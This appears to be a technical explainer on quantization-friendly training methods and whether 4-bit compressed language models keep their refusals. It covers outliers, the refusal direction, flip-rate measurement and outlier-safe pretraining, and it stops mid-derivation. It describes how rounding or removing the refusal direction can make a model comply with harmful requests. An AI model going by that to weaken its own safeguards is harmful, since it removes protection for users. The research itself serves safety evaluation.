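# Quantization-friendly training and whether it preserves refusal in compressed language models

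## Rounding, outliers and refusal

Quantization shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers in fewer bits. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. The compressed model loses accuracy because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, and every number has to be rounded to one of them. Engineers mostly judge this damage by how well the compressed model predicts text and answers benchmark questions. Some of their methods for limiting it change how the model is trained, so that rounding does less harm later.

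Chat models also learn to decline harmful requests. There is much less research on whether a model built to round well still declines them after compression.

### Rounding to a grid

A quantizer replaces each number with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the standard form. With a step size $s$ (also called the scale), an integer zero-point $z$ and a bit-width $b$, a number $x$ becomes the integer

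$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}(x/s) + z;\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\right),$$

and the network then computes with $\hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$. The clamp turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above $2^b - 1$ into $2^b - 1$. The zero-point shifts the grid to fit a lopsided range, while making sure that a true zero still lands exactly on a grid point.

A number inside the grid's range moves by at most half a step when it is rounded, and a number outside the range is clipped to the nearest edge. With a fixed number of bits, widening the step reduces clipping but increases rounding error.

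Many quantizers use a simpler, symmetric version with $z = 0$. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) gives its step as $\max(|X|)/(2^{b-1} - 1)$, which is $\max(|X|)/7$ at 4 bits. The largest absolute value therefore sets the step for every value on the same grid.

If the largest number in a row is 0.8, the rounding step is 0.8/7 = 0.114, and the rounded row still resembles the original. Adding a single value of 40 raises the step to 40/7 = 5.7, and everything smaller than about 2.9 rounds to zero.

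| Original value | 4 bits, without the 40 | 4 bits, with the 40 | 8 bits, with the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.35 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −0.20 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outlier of 40 does less damage at 8 bits, where the step is 40/127 = 0.31. That step is coarse, but most values in the row still don't round to zero, which is why outliers matter much more at 4 bits than at 8. Clipping the 40 to 0.8 would keep the fine grid but introduce an error of 39.2 in that one value. Whether the network can tolerate this error depends on the value's function.

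Czakó and colleagues note that if rounding errors are spread evenly from minus half a step to plus half a step, their variance is the step squared divided by 12. Doubling the step therefore quadruples the variance. The formula assumes that the values range over many steps, so it fails for the row with the 40, where the small numbers round to zero.

### What gets rounded, and when

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies these lists by large matrices whose entries, the weights, stay fixed after training. The lists computed along the way are the activations, and they differ with every input. The key-value cache stores some of these activations, a key vector and a value vector per layer for every earlier token, which the model uses to produce each new token. Xu,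 Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) point out in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that this cache dominates memory use in long conversations. Engineers can quantize the weights, the activations and the cache independently. The shorthand W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both.

Weights are usually the easier target. In LLaMA2-7B, Czakó and colleagues found that magnitudes varied less from channel to channel in the weights than in the activations, though they looked at one model and a sample of 128 tokens. Most of the compressed models that people download are weight-only, and three names recur among them:

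- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the weights still to come so that they compensate for the error already made.
- AWQ uses the size of the activations to find the weights that matter most, and *CodeGEMM* (2025) describes how it rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, and its quantized types round weights in small blocks with a scale for each block.

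Quantizers differ in how many numbers share one grid, and GGUF's blocks are one option. A per-tensor quantizer uses a single step for a whole matrix, so one extreme entry makes the rounding coarser for the whole matrix. A per-channel quantizer gives each row or column its own step. A per-group quantizer uses a separate step for every, say, 64 numbers, so a 40 affects the rounding of only the 63 other numbers in its group. Smaller groups require more storage and arithmetic. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

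Finer grids give limited help with activations. A matrix multiplication adds up products across channels (the positions in a token's list of numbers), and integer hardware can do the sum efficiently only if all the terms share a scale. A quantizer can therefore easily give each token its own step, but not each channel. If one channel is extreme for every token, separate steps per token don't isolate the extreme values, because every token's row contains one.

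Engineers also choose whether to account for rounding during training or only afterward. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model without further training, at most using a small sample of text to choose the step sizes. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates rounding in the forward pass, where the model computes its output, so that training can find weights that still work once rounded. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give gradient descent no signal, so the backward pass usually treats rounding as if it left the values unchanged. According to Nagel and colleagues, PTQ is mostly sufficient at 8 bits, while QAT takes more effort but gives better results at lower bit-widths.

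### Outliers

The value of 40 in the example is realistic. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that large transformers develop "outlier features", which are channels whose values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 such values per sequence, all in six channels.

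Such a channel is called an outlier channel, and it makes a coarse grid less accurate. In their measurements, using one 8-bit step per tensor raised the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08 (lower is better), which was worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter model quantized the same way. Keeping the few outlier channels in 16 bits and giving the other numbers finer 8-bit grids brought perplexity back to 12.45.

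Massive activations are a different phenomenon from outlier channels, though the names are often confused. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as single values that exceed 100 and are at least around 1,000 times the median of their hidden state. They appear at very few tokens, often the first one in the text or a full stop. LLaMA2-7B has at most four among some 40,000 values, and the largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. In the two LLaMA2 models tested, none of the channels that held massive activations met the Dettmers definition of an outlier channel.

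Sun and colleagues then set the four values to zero, and the model's perplexity went to infinity. When they instead set the values to their average over many texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. So the model depends on these values as constants, and a quantizer that clipped them hard would probably severely damage the model's performance.

Massive activations are still the norm, but some recent models do without them. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 recent open models over the same 5,000 text samples and found massive activations in 20 of them. The largest value in Gemma3-27B was close to 700,000. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models did not meet the definition because their activations were small throughout. *G²PTQ* (2026) notes that some new architectures aim to avoid massive activations.

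A common summary of how extreme a set of numbers gets is its kurtosis:

$$\text{Kurt}[X] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The fourth power makes values far from the mean count for a great deal. A uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely, has a kurtosis of 1.8, and a normal distribution (the bell curve) has 3. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3, so that the bell curve scores zero.

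*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way, and 0.04 in one trained to prevent outliers. A single spike among roughly 1,800 otherwise equal numbers would give the first figure. However, kurtosis does not depend on the overall size of the numbers, so multiplying every activation by ten makes the quantization step ten times larger without changing the kurtosis.

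### Perplexity

The usual check on a quantized model is its perplexity on ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Dettmers and colleagues relied on it because they found it very sensitive to damage from quantization.

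Perplexity is computed from an average over many tokens, nearly all of which have nothing to do with refusing a request. A 3% rise in perplexity corresponds to an average loss of about 0.03 in log-probability per token, which could come from a small loss on every token or a large loss on a few.

### What refusal is, and how to count it

After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations and reward the replies that people prefer, which teaches it to answer most requests and refuse some. Xu and colleagues call refusal "a behavior, not a likelihood". A model may predict text very well and still comply with a request it used to refuse.

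Whether a chat model refuses or complies seems to depend largely on a single direction in its activation space, a particular pattern of values across the channels. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found the direction by averaging each model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then taking the difference. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and one warned that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

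Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more prompts, including harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) reviews further findings that whole families of directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. It seems safest to say that one direction can largely control refusal without containing everything that goes into it.

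Rounding disturbs a model's activations, and part of that disturbance lies along the direction in activation space associated with refusal. The quantized model could therefore answer a prompt that the original only narrowly refused. This last step is inferred from the geometry, and experiments are needed to show how far it holds in practice.

Any such experiment needs a definition of refusal. A simple method is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used this method but warned that it cannot tell whether a reply is coherent or harmful, so they also used Llama Guard 2 to judge each reply safe or unsafe. The two scores can disagree when a compressed model produces gibberish. Its replies contain no stock phrases, so the phrase search counts no refusals, but Llama Guard 2 may well judge them safe. Xu and colleagues used a classifier called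 WildGuard to label each reply as refusal or compliance, and checked its labels against human ones. Agreement was 0.86 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The counting needs care too. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and its quantized copy refuses 88. The refusal shift is a mere two points. But the copy may have answered seven prompts that the original refused, and refused five that the original answered. The seven are refusal flips, and Xu and colleagues divide them by the original's refusals:

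$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{prompts the original refuses and the copy answers}}{\text{prompts the original refuses}} = \frac{7}{90} \approx 7.8\%.$$

Churn, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, is 12%. This copy would look almost unharmed if a study reported only the shift. Arditi and Xu both had their models pick the most probable token at every step, so random sampling could not cause label changes.

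### The question

Suppose a developer trains a model with few outliers, so that its 4-bit copy has small rounding steps and nearly the original perplexity. Does that copy also keep more of its refusals than an ordinary model's 4-bit copy?

On the optimistic view, quantization-friendly training preserves refusal because refusal uses the same weights and activations as everything else the model does. If rounding error is small everywhere, it is also small along the refusal direction, so a developer who suppresses outliers would protect refusal without working on it separately.

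Others prefer to avoid rounding the model after training rather than reduce the error it causes. If the developer does all training, including safety training, at the precision in which the model will ship, no later conversion can damage it. The developer can then test refusal in the same model that users will get.

On the sceptical view, refusal can fail even when a model's general performance holds up, so someone has to measure it in each compressed copy and protect it deliberately. Xu and colleagues found some evidence for this in a model that lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit key-value cache, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

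The direct test would be to quantize an outlier-suppressed model and a matched ordinary one, then count the prompts on which each switches between refusing and complying. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so each of these answers rests partly on inference.

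## The case for suppressing outliers during training

The optimistic view rests on three claims. First, a developer can train a model so that few outliers form. Second, rounding such a model's numbers to 4 bits degrades its performance less. Third, a model that loses less performance overall also keeps more of its refusals.

The researchers who developed outlier-suppressing training argued for the first two claims because they cared about benchmark quality. Park and colleagues, for example, tested their models on perplexity and on ten benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of which involves refusing a request. The third claim is an inference from results like theirs.

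The geometric argument for it rests on an inequality. Suppose rounding changes a token's activations by an error vector $e$, and let $r$ be a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction. The activations then shift by $r \cdot e$ along that direction, and

$$|r \cdot e| \le \|e\|.$$

A smaller error therefore lowers the maximum shift, but the inequality does not show how large a shift would turn a refusal into an answer.

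### Flattening the weights

An early method of this kind came from image recognition. In *Robust Quantization*, Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues (2020) wanted one network that would work at several bit-widths and on many chips, each with its own way of rounding. Developers of open language models have much the same problem, because they release the weights and other people choose the compressed format.

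Their method, kurtosis regularization (KURE), adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_p + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\text{Kurt}[W_i] - 1.8\right|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the ordinary task loss, $W_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$, $N$ is the number of layers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss rises whenever a layer's weights have a kurtosis other than 1.8.

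The target is the kurtosis of a uniform distribution, which suits an evenly spaced grid. Trained weights usually follow a bell curve or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. If they were instead spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$, a $b$-bit grid could cover exactly that range with a step of $2a/2^b$ and clip almost nothing. At 4 bits, the mean squared error would be 1/256 of the weights' variance, or about 0.4%. For a bell curve, the error formula that Shkolnik and colleagues use gives about 1% of the variance, even with the best compromise between clipping the tails and stretching the grid to cover them.

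They also offer a proof that a badly chosen step size increases error less for a flat distribution than for a bell curve. The proof is flawed because it puts the second derivative of the bell curve's error between −4 and −11/6 at the step size where the error is smallest, and a second derivative can't be negative at a minimum.

Quantization-aware training on its own can make a network heavily dependent on one particular quantizer. When Shkolnik and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, with simulated 4-bit rounding, its accuracy was 68.3%, but changing the quantizer's step size by just 2% reduced it to below 10%. With the kurtosis penalty added, the same change reduced accuracy only modestly.

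In another experiment, they fine-tuned finished networks with the penalty and then quantized them without further training. With 3-bit weights and activations, ResNet-50 reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 38.4% without the penalty. Its accuracy before quantization was about the same either way (76.3% and 76.1%). They also tried other kurtosis targets on ResNet-18, and 1.8 worked best.

All of these networks classify images, and the penalty acts on their weights, whereas in language models the activations are usually harder to round than the weights. When Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) penalized the kurtosis of a language model's weights in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, training became unstable unless the penalty was so weak that it had practically no effect.

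### Regularizing activations in a language model

Nrusimha and colleagues first studied how outliers form by recording the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model as it trained on 50 billion tokens. They counted a channel as an outlier if its average absolute value was more than six times the average over all channels. Outlier channels appeared early and multiplied quickly, and then their share slowly fell and levelled off. Most were in the inputs of layers that read directly from the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Saved checkpoints of two public models, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, showed a similar pattern, although OLMo's outliers took longer to develop.

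The outlier channels examined closely were shifted, meaning that each took values around some point far from zero, while ordinary channels took values around zero. This shift makes an outlier channel large for nearly every token.

The first part of their method simulated 4-bit rounding of each layer's inputs during training, with clipping limits that gradient descent could adjust. The resulting model worked well with 4-bit activations, but its weights had become harder to round because training had moved some of the extreme values from the activations into the weights. This can happen because a layer multiplies each input channel by a row of weights, so dividing a channel by ten and multiplying its row by ten leaves the output unchanged.

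The second part discourages this move. Nrusimha and colleagues penalized the kurtosis of a layer's outputs, because very large weights tend to give those outputs a heavy tail. The table below gives perplexities for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Training method | Before rounding the weights | 4-bit weights and activations, simple rounding | 4-bit weights and activations, GPTQ |
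|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.57 | 11,855 | 113,233 |
| Kurtosis penalty only | 23.72 | 8,140 | 8,720 |
| Simulated rounding only | 24.30 | 27.76 | 25.32 |
| Both | 24.10 | 24.90 | 24.57 |

(In the last two rows, the activations already have 4 bits in the first column.)

The kurtosis penalty barely helped by itself, but combined with simulated rounding it made the weights noticeably easier to quantize. The difference was larger at 3 bits, where simple rounding gave a perplexity of 46.47 without the penalty and 30.46 with it. Training was about 10% slower than usual, even with custom GPU code.

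They had much less success when they took an ordinary finished model with 300 million parameters and fine-tuned it with simulated rounding for another billion tokens. Even after an extensive search for good settings, the 4-bit version's perplexity was 16% higher than the original's, and longer fine-tuning didn't help. Models trained with simulated rounding from the start could learn to clip their outliers harmlessly, but the fine-tuned ones struggled to learn this.

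This experiment gives little reason to suppress outliers if only the weights will be quantized. When GPTQ rounded the ordinary model's weights to 4 bits and left its activations at 16, perplexity rose only from 23.57 to 24.10, still slightly better than the fully treated 4-bit model's 24.57. The case for suppressing outliers is much stronger when the activations must be quantized too.

### Attention that needs to do nothing

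Penalties act on extreme values without addressing their cause. One proposed cause is the attention mechanism, by which each token gathers information from others. An attention head gives every visible token a score, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors:

$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when it would be most useful for it to contribute nothing. Trained heads often put nearly all of the weight on a common token, such as a full stop, whose value vector is close to zero. This makes the head's output close to zero too, which researchers call a "no-op".

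*Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) explains how training an attention head to do nothing (a no-op) could lead to outliers. A softmax weight reaches zero only if the gap between two scores is infinite. At a gap of 5, the lower-scoring token still gets 0.7% as much weight as the higher-scoring one, and at a gap of 10 it gets 0.005%. Training can therefore always bring the head a little closer to a true no-op by pushing the scores further apart. A wide gap requires large activations, and longer training makes the problem worse.

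Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort proposed two remedies in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). The first, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and then cuts them off at 0 and 1:

$$\text{clip}\left((\zeta - \gamma)\cdot\text{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\right), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0.$$

For BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, the best settings were $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -3.2/T$, where $T$ is the maximum text length. With 128 tokens, $\gamma$ is −0.025, and every softmax weight below about 2.4% becomes exactly zero. A modest gap between scores is therefore enough for a no-op, and training stops pushing the scores apart because the clipped weights pass back no gradient.

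The second remedy, gated attention, multiplies the head's contribution by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from its input. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. In BERT-base, both remedies still allowed partial no-ops without requiring strong outliers elsewhere in the network.

Liao and Monz confirmed that clipped softmax makes BERT much easier to quantize. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 4.71 to 4,612.6 in an ordinary BERT-base, but only from 4.51 to 4.93 in the clipped version. However, the clipped model scored lower when they fine-tuned the unquantized models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, averaging 68.1 against the ordinary model's 81.7.

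Liao and Monz trace most of this loss to text length. Pretraining used texts of one fixed length, while the fine-tuning examples varied. The average attention weight is 0.8% in a text of 128 tokens, which is small enough for clipping to remove, but 5% in a text of 20 tokens, so clipping keeps typical weights. The same attention head therefore behaves differently on short texts. Their variant, which adjusts $\gamma$ to the length of the text, raised the GLUE score to 73.8, still well short of the ordinary model.

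Clipped softmax did worse than ordinary softmax in OPT-125M, a small model that generates text from left to right, with an 8-bit perplexity of 37.20 compared with 21.18. Each token in such a model attends to a different number of earlier tokens, so the length problem already arises during pretraining. The adjusted variant lowered perplexity to 18.33. But at 350 million parameters, even the adjusted variant did significantly worse than ordinary softmax after quantization.

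The GLUE result is directly relevant to refusal because chat models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. Clipped BERT had better perplexity, with and without quantization, but it was worse at the tasks it learned in fine-tuning. Although BERT is very different from a modern chat model, a developer who changes the architecture to suppress outliers should check how well the new model refuses before anyone compresses it.

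### Normalization layers

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in a different part of the network, the normalization layers. These layers keep training stable by rescaling each token's activations to a standard size, and most then multiply every channel by its own learned factor. Earlier researchers had blamed these factors for outliers, but outliers still formed when the team trained a model without them. That model had the highest kurtosis of those they compared.

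So they removed the normalization layers and found other ways to keep training stable. Their "Outlier Protected" block scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream, by a factor that shrinks with the square root of the network's depth. It also limits the size of the attention scores, because otherwise each token can end up attending to a single other token, which destabilizes training. A third, optional change rescales the inputs to the nonlinear part of each layer.

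The block didn't hurt the models' predictions. At 1.2 billion parameters, the ordinary and the protected model both reached a perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, the two had similar losses, but the ordinary model's kurtosis averaged over 600 across layers, while the protected model's peaked below 10. He et al. compute kurtosis from the average size of each channel. It is 1 when all channels are equally large and equals the number of channels when one dominates completely, so the figures aren't comparable with Park's. The 7-billion-parameter runs used only 6 billion tokens, but a run of about 90 billion tokens at 1.2 billion parameters gave similar results.

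Their explanation involves how similar the tokens are to each other inside the network. Let $X$ be a matrix of activations with $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ channels as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d \cdot \text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \ne j} \left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} \left(X X^\top\right)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. If the vectors all have the same length, it equals $nd^2$ when they are perpendicular and $n^2d^2$ when they are identical. As the tokens grow alike, the left side must grow too, through either the kurtosis or the second term, which measures how strongly channels vary together. Because the second term could account for the growth, He and colleagues don't claim a full proof. But in their 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where the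 average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical.

This fits what Nrusimha and colleagues saw. A channel whose values cluster far from zero adds the same large component to every token, which makes the tokens alike. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar effect in models trained with 4-bit floating-point numbers, where an average shared across tokens grows during training and accounts for more and more of the extreme values. Its proposed method, Averis, separates this average from the rest of the activations before rounding.

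### Why the optimizer matters

He and colleagues found a further cause in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most language models use Adam or its close relative AdamW. For each individual weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

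where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The division gives every weight its own step length. A weight with consistently tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

The direction of an Adam step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 0.1). Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, in proportion to (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.19, 2.05). Adam again moves equally along both axes, but in the original coordinates that step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move.

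Each channel in a language model is an axis of its activation space. Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, which researchers describe as giving the network a "privileged basis". This helps explain why extreme values line up with single channels, since an optimizer whose updates didn't depend on the axes would not favor building up a large value in one channel over spreading it across hundreds. It is less clear why the values become so large, though He and colleagues found that lower learning rates and a larger $\epsilon$ in Adam both reduced them.

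An experiment tested this explanation by changing the axes. The SOAP optimizer rotates the weights into coordinates derived from past gradients, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates back. Far fewer outliers formed with SOAP than with Adam, even though only the axes differ. The table shows the effect on OPT-125M's perplexity.

| Architecture and optimizer | Before quantization | 8-bit weights and activations |
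|---|---|---|
| Standard, AdamW | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Gated attention, AdamW | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| Outlier Protected, AdamW | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Standard, SOAP | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention, SOAP | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected, SOAP | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The SOAP runs also used a higher learning rate and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), so the optimizer isn't the only difference between the two halves of the table. Those two changes improved the AdamW models before quantization but tended to bring outliers back. With dropout removed, for instance, the 8-bit perplexity of the AdamW model with gated attention rose from 16.2 to 18.7. These are 8-bit results for a very small model, and He and colleagues left lower precisions to future work.

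SOAP and similar optimizers are expensive. Park and colleagues measured a relative called Shampoo at 75.5% of Adam's training speed and chose a cheaper optimizer, Muon. Muon treats the gradients of a whole weight matrix as a single object. Any matrix $G$ has a singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits it into separate directions, with the strength of each one on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Muon sets all the strengths to 1:

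$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; UV^\top.$$

If the singular values of the gradient matrix are 100, 5 and 0.2, Muon's update moves equally far along all three directions. Computing the singular value decomposition would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. It ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed and used a third less memory.

The update treats all channels the same way because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the channels with a matrix $R$ turns the gradient into $RU\Sigma V^\top$ and the update into $RUV^\top$, which is the old update rotated.

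### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

When Park and colleagues replaced Adam with Muon and changed nothing else, kurtosis stayed almost as high as before. They concluded that outliers can enter at several points and then spread through the network, so they blocked outliers at two more of these points.

One is the normalization layer. A learned factor for each channel lets training amplify particular channels, whatever the optimizer does. Removing the factors entirely caused trouble, because activations were too small early in training and learning slowed down. Fixing the scale at 1 made training unstable later. Single-Scale RMSNorm is a compromise in which one learned number $\gamma$ scales all channels together:

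$$\text{SSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x}{\|x\|_2}.$$

He et al. found that outliers form even without separate factors, but they trained their models with Adam. The two results are compatible if the factors and the optimizer can each cause outliers, in which case a developer has to deal with both.

Outliers can also enter through the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Using Muon on such large tables reduces training speed by another 6%, and earlier work had found that models learn better when Adam handles them. Xu (2026) notes in *Survey of Optimizers* that practical Muon setups generally leave many parameters outside the hidden layers to AdamW. But Adam can then reintroduce outliers, so Park and colleagues placed a learned square matrix after the embedding table and another before the output layer to spread any large values across many channels.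 After training, a developer can multiply these matrices into the neighbouring tables, so the finished model needs no extra layers.

They first tested the components on 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. These runs produced the excess kurtosis figures of 0.04 and 1,818.56, and only the full combination kept kurtosis near zero throughout training. They then trained two models of the same size on 1 trillion tokens, one with Adam and one with the full method, and rounded the weights and activations of both to 4 bits. The method added 2% to the training time.

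| Benchmark | Adam, unquantized | Adam, 4-bit | Outlier-safe, unquantized | Outlier-safe, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 45.9 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 35.7 |
| ARC (science questions) | 59.5 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 45.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.1 | 49.0 | 75.5 | 65.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 23.9 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

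The Adam model's average fell to roughly the level of guessing at 4 bits. Twelve public models of similar size did about as badly, with 4-bit averages between 26.2 and 29.3. The outlier-safe model scored 1.5 points below the Adam model before quantization and 9.2 points above it afterward. This is good evidence for the first two claims at this size, because the two models had the same training data and differed mainly in the components meant to prevent outliers.

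But the outlier-safe model still lost 8.7 points on average, and the losses were very uneven. It kept about 80% of its ARC score, a third of its TriviaQA score and almost none of its GSM8K score. ARC is multiple choice, while TriviaQA and GSM8K require the model to produce its own answer. The losses varied so much between tasks that the average gives little idea of what would happen to another ability, such as refusal.

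The advantage also depends on how carefully someone quantizes the model. With simple 4-bit rounding, the Adam model's perplexity was 14,475.51 and the outlier-safe model's was 45.92. With SpinQuant, which applies learned rotations to a finished model to spread its outliers across channels, the figures were 14.94 and 13.66. The outlier-safe model did better with every quantizer Park and colleagues tried, but a good quantizer removed most of the difference. A developer who expects users to quantize carelessly has more to gain from outlier-safe training than one who controls the quantization.

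Park and colleagues also found that their model still concentrated attention on the first tokens of a text, as ordinary models do, but had no massive activations, which complicates the no-op account. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a head can raise the score of one token instead of pushing all the others far down. A head can therefore perform a no-op without creating outliers, and extreme values may be just the solution that ordinary training happens to reach.

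### From pretraining to refusal

The experiments tested language models that had only been pretrained. Refusal training comes later and usually uses AdamW. The optimistic argument therefore also requires that a model with no outliers after pretraining still has few after it learns to refuse.

Some components of Outlier-Safe Pre-Training might not last through fine-tuning. The single-scale normalization stays in place because it is part of the architecture. Muon's protection ends when the developer switches to AdamW, and the embedding matrices stop working as a separate safeguard if the developer merges them into the neighbouring tables before fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning is short and generally uses low learning rates, which He and colleagues linked to fewer outliers. Only measurements can settle which of these effects matters more.

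*S2D* (2026) reports that outliers get worse with the scale and duration of AdamW pretraining, which is indirect evidence that further training with AdamW could add to them. It also shows that fine-tuning can reduce outliers when it is designed to. Its method, Selective Spectral Decay, acts on the singular values of a network's matrices, either during fine-tuning or as a separate step afterwards, and it improved results with 4-bit weights and activations. Nrusimha and colleagues had failed to repair a finished model by fine-tuning it with simulated rounding, so the choice of method seems to matter a great deal.

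*S2D* also reports large outliers with both AdamW and Muon. This need not contradict Park and colleagues, who also found that Muon needed help from the other components. In addition, *S2D* mainly corrects models already pretrained with AdamW, and switching to Muon at that stage may be too late.

Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, set out to test directly whether the optimizer used in fine-tuning affects how much quantization damages a model. They planned to compare Llama 3.2 3B models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon after rounding their weights to 4 bits with GPTQ. Their training software silently replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so the two groups received the same treatment. Quantizing the same model repeatedly also changed its scores by up to several points. In a correction notice, they tell readers not to rely on their original finding that Muon's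 models held up better on six of eight benchmarks. A new study is in preparation. For now, a developer who fine-tunes an outlier-safe model to refuse would have to measure its activations again before counting on small rounding errors.

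## The case for training at the precision that will be shipped

Suppressing outliers makes a later rounding step less harmful, while training and testing a model at the precision in which it will ship removes that step. The flip rate between the tested model and the shipped one is then zero by definition, however many outliers the model has.

Training this way could also help refusal directly. Suppose rounding would make a model answer a harmful request. With PTQ, the developer finds out only by testing the compressed copy. If safety training includes the rounding, the harmful answer appears during training, the loss penalizes it, and the weights change until the rounded model refuses. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of how models represent refusal.

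A flip rate of zero doesn't mean the model refuses well, because a low-bit model might learn to refuse less reliably than a 16-bit one would have. But the developer would see this in testing, before release.

### How a network learns with rounded weights

Gradient descent changes each weight by a tiny amount at a time, usually far less than the distance between grid points. If the training program stored only rounded weights, nearly every change would disappear at the next rounding. It therefore keeps a second, more precise copy, called the master weights or latent weights. Nargund and Shukla (2026), in *TernaryLM*, set out the cycle for a small language model whose weights take only three values:

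1. Round the master weights $W$ to get $W_q$.
2. Run the text through the network with $W_q$ and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_q$.
4. Use that gradient to update $W$, then round again.

The fourth step involves a deliberate fiction. By the chain rule, the gradient for the master weights is

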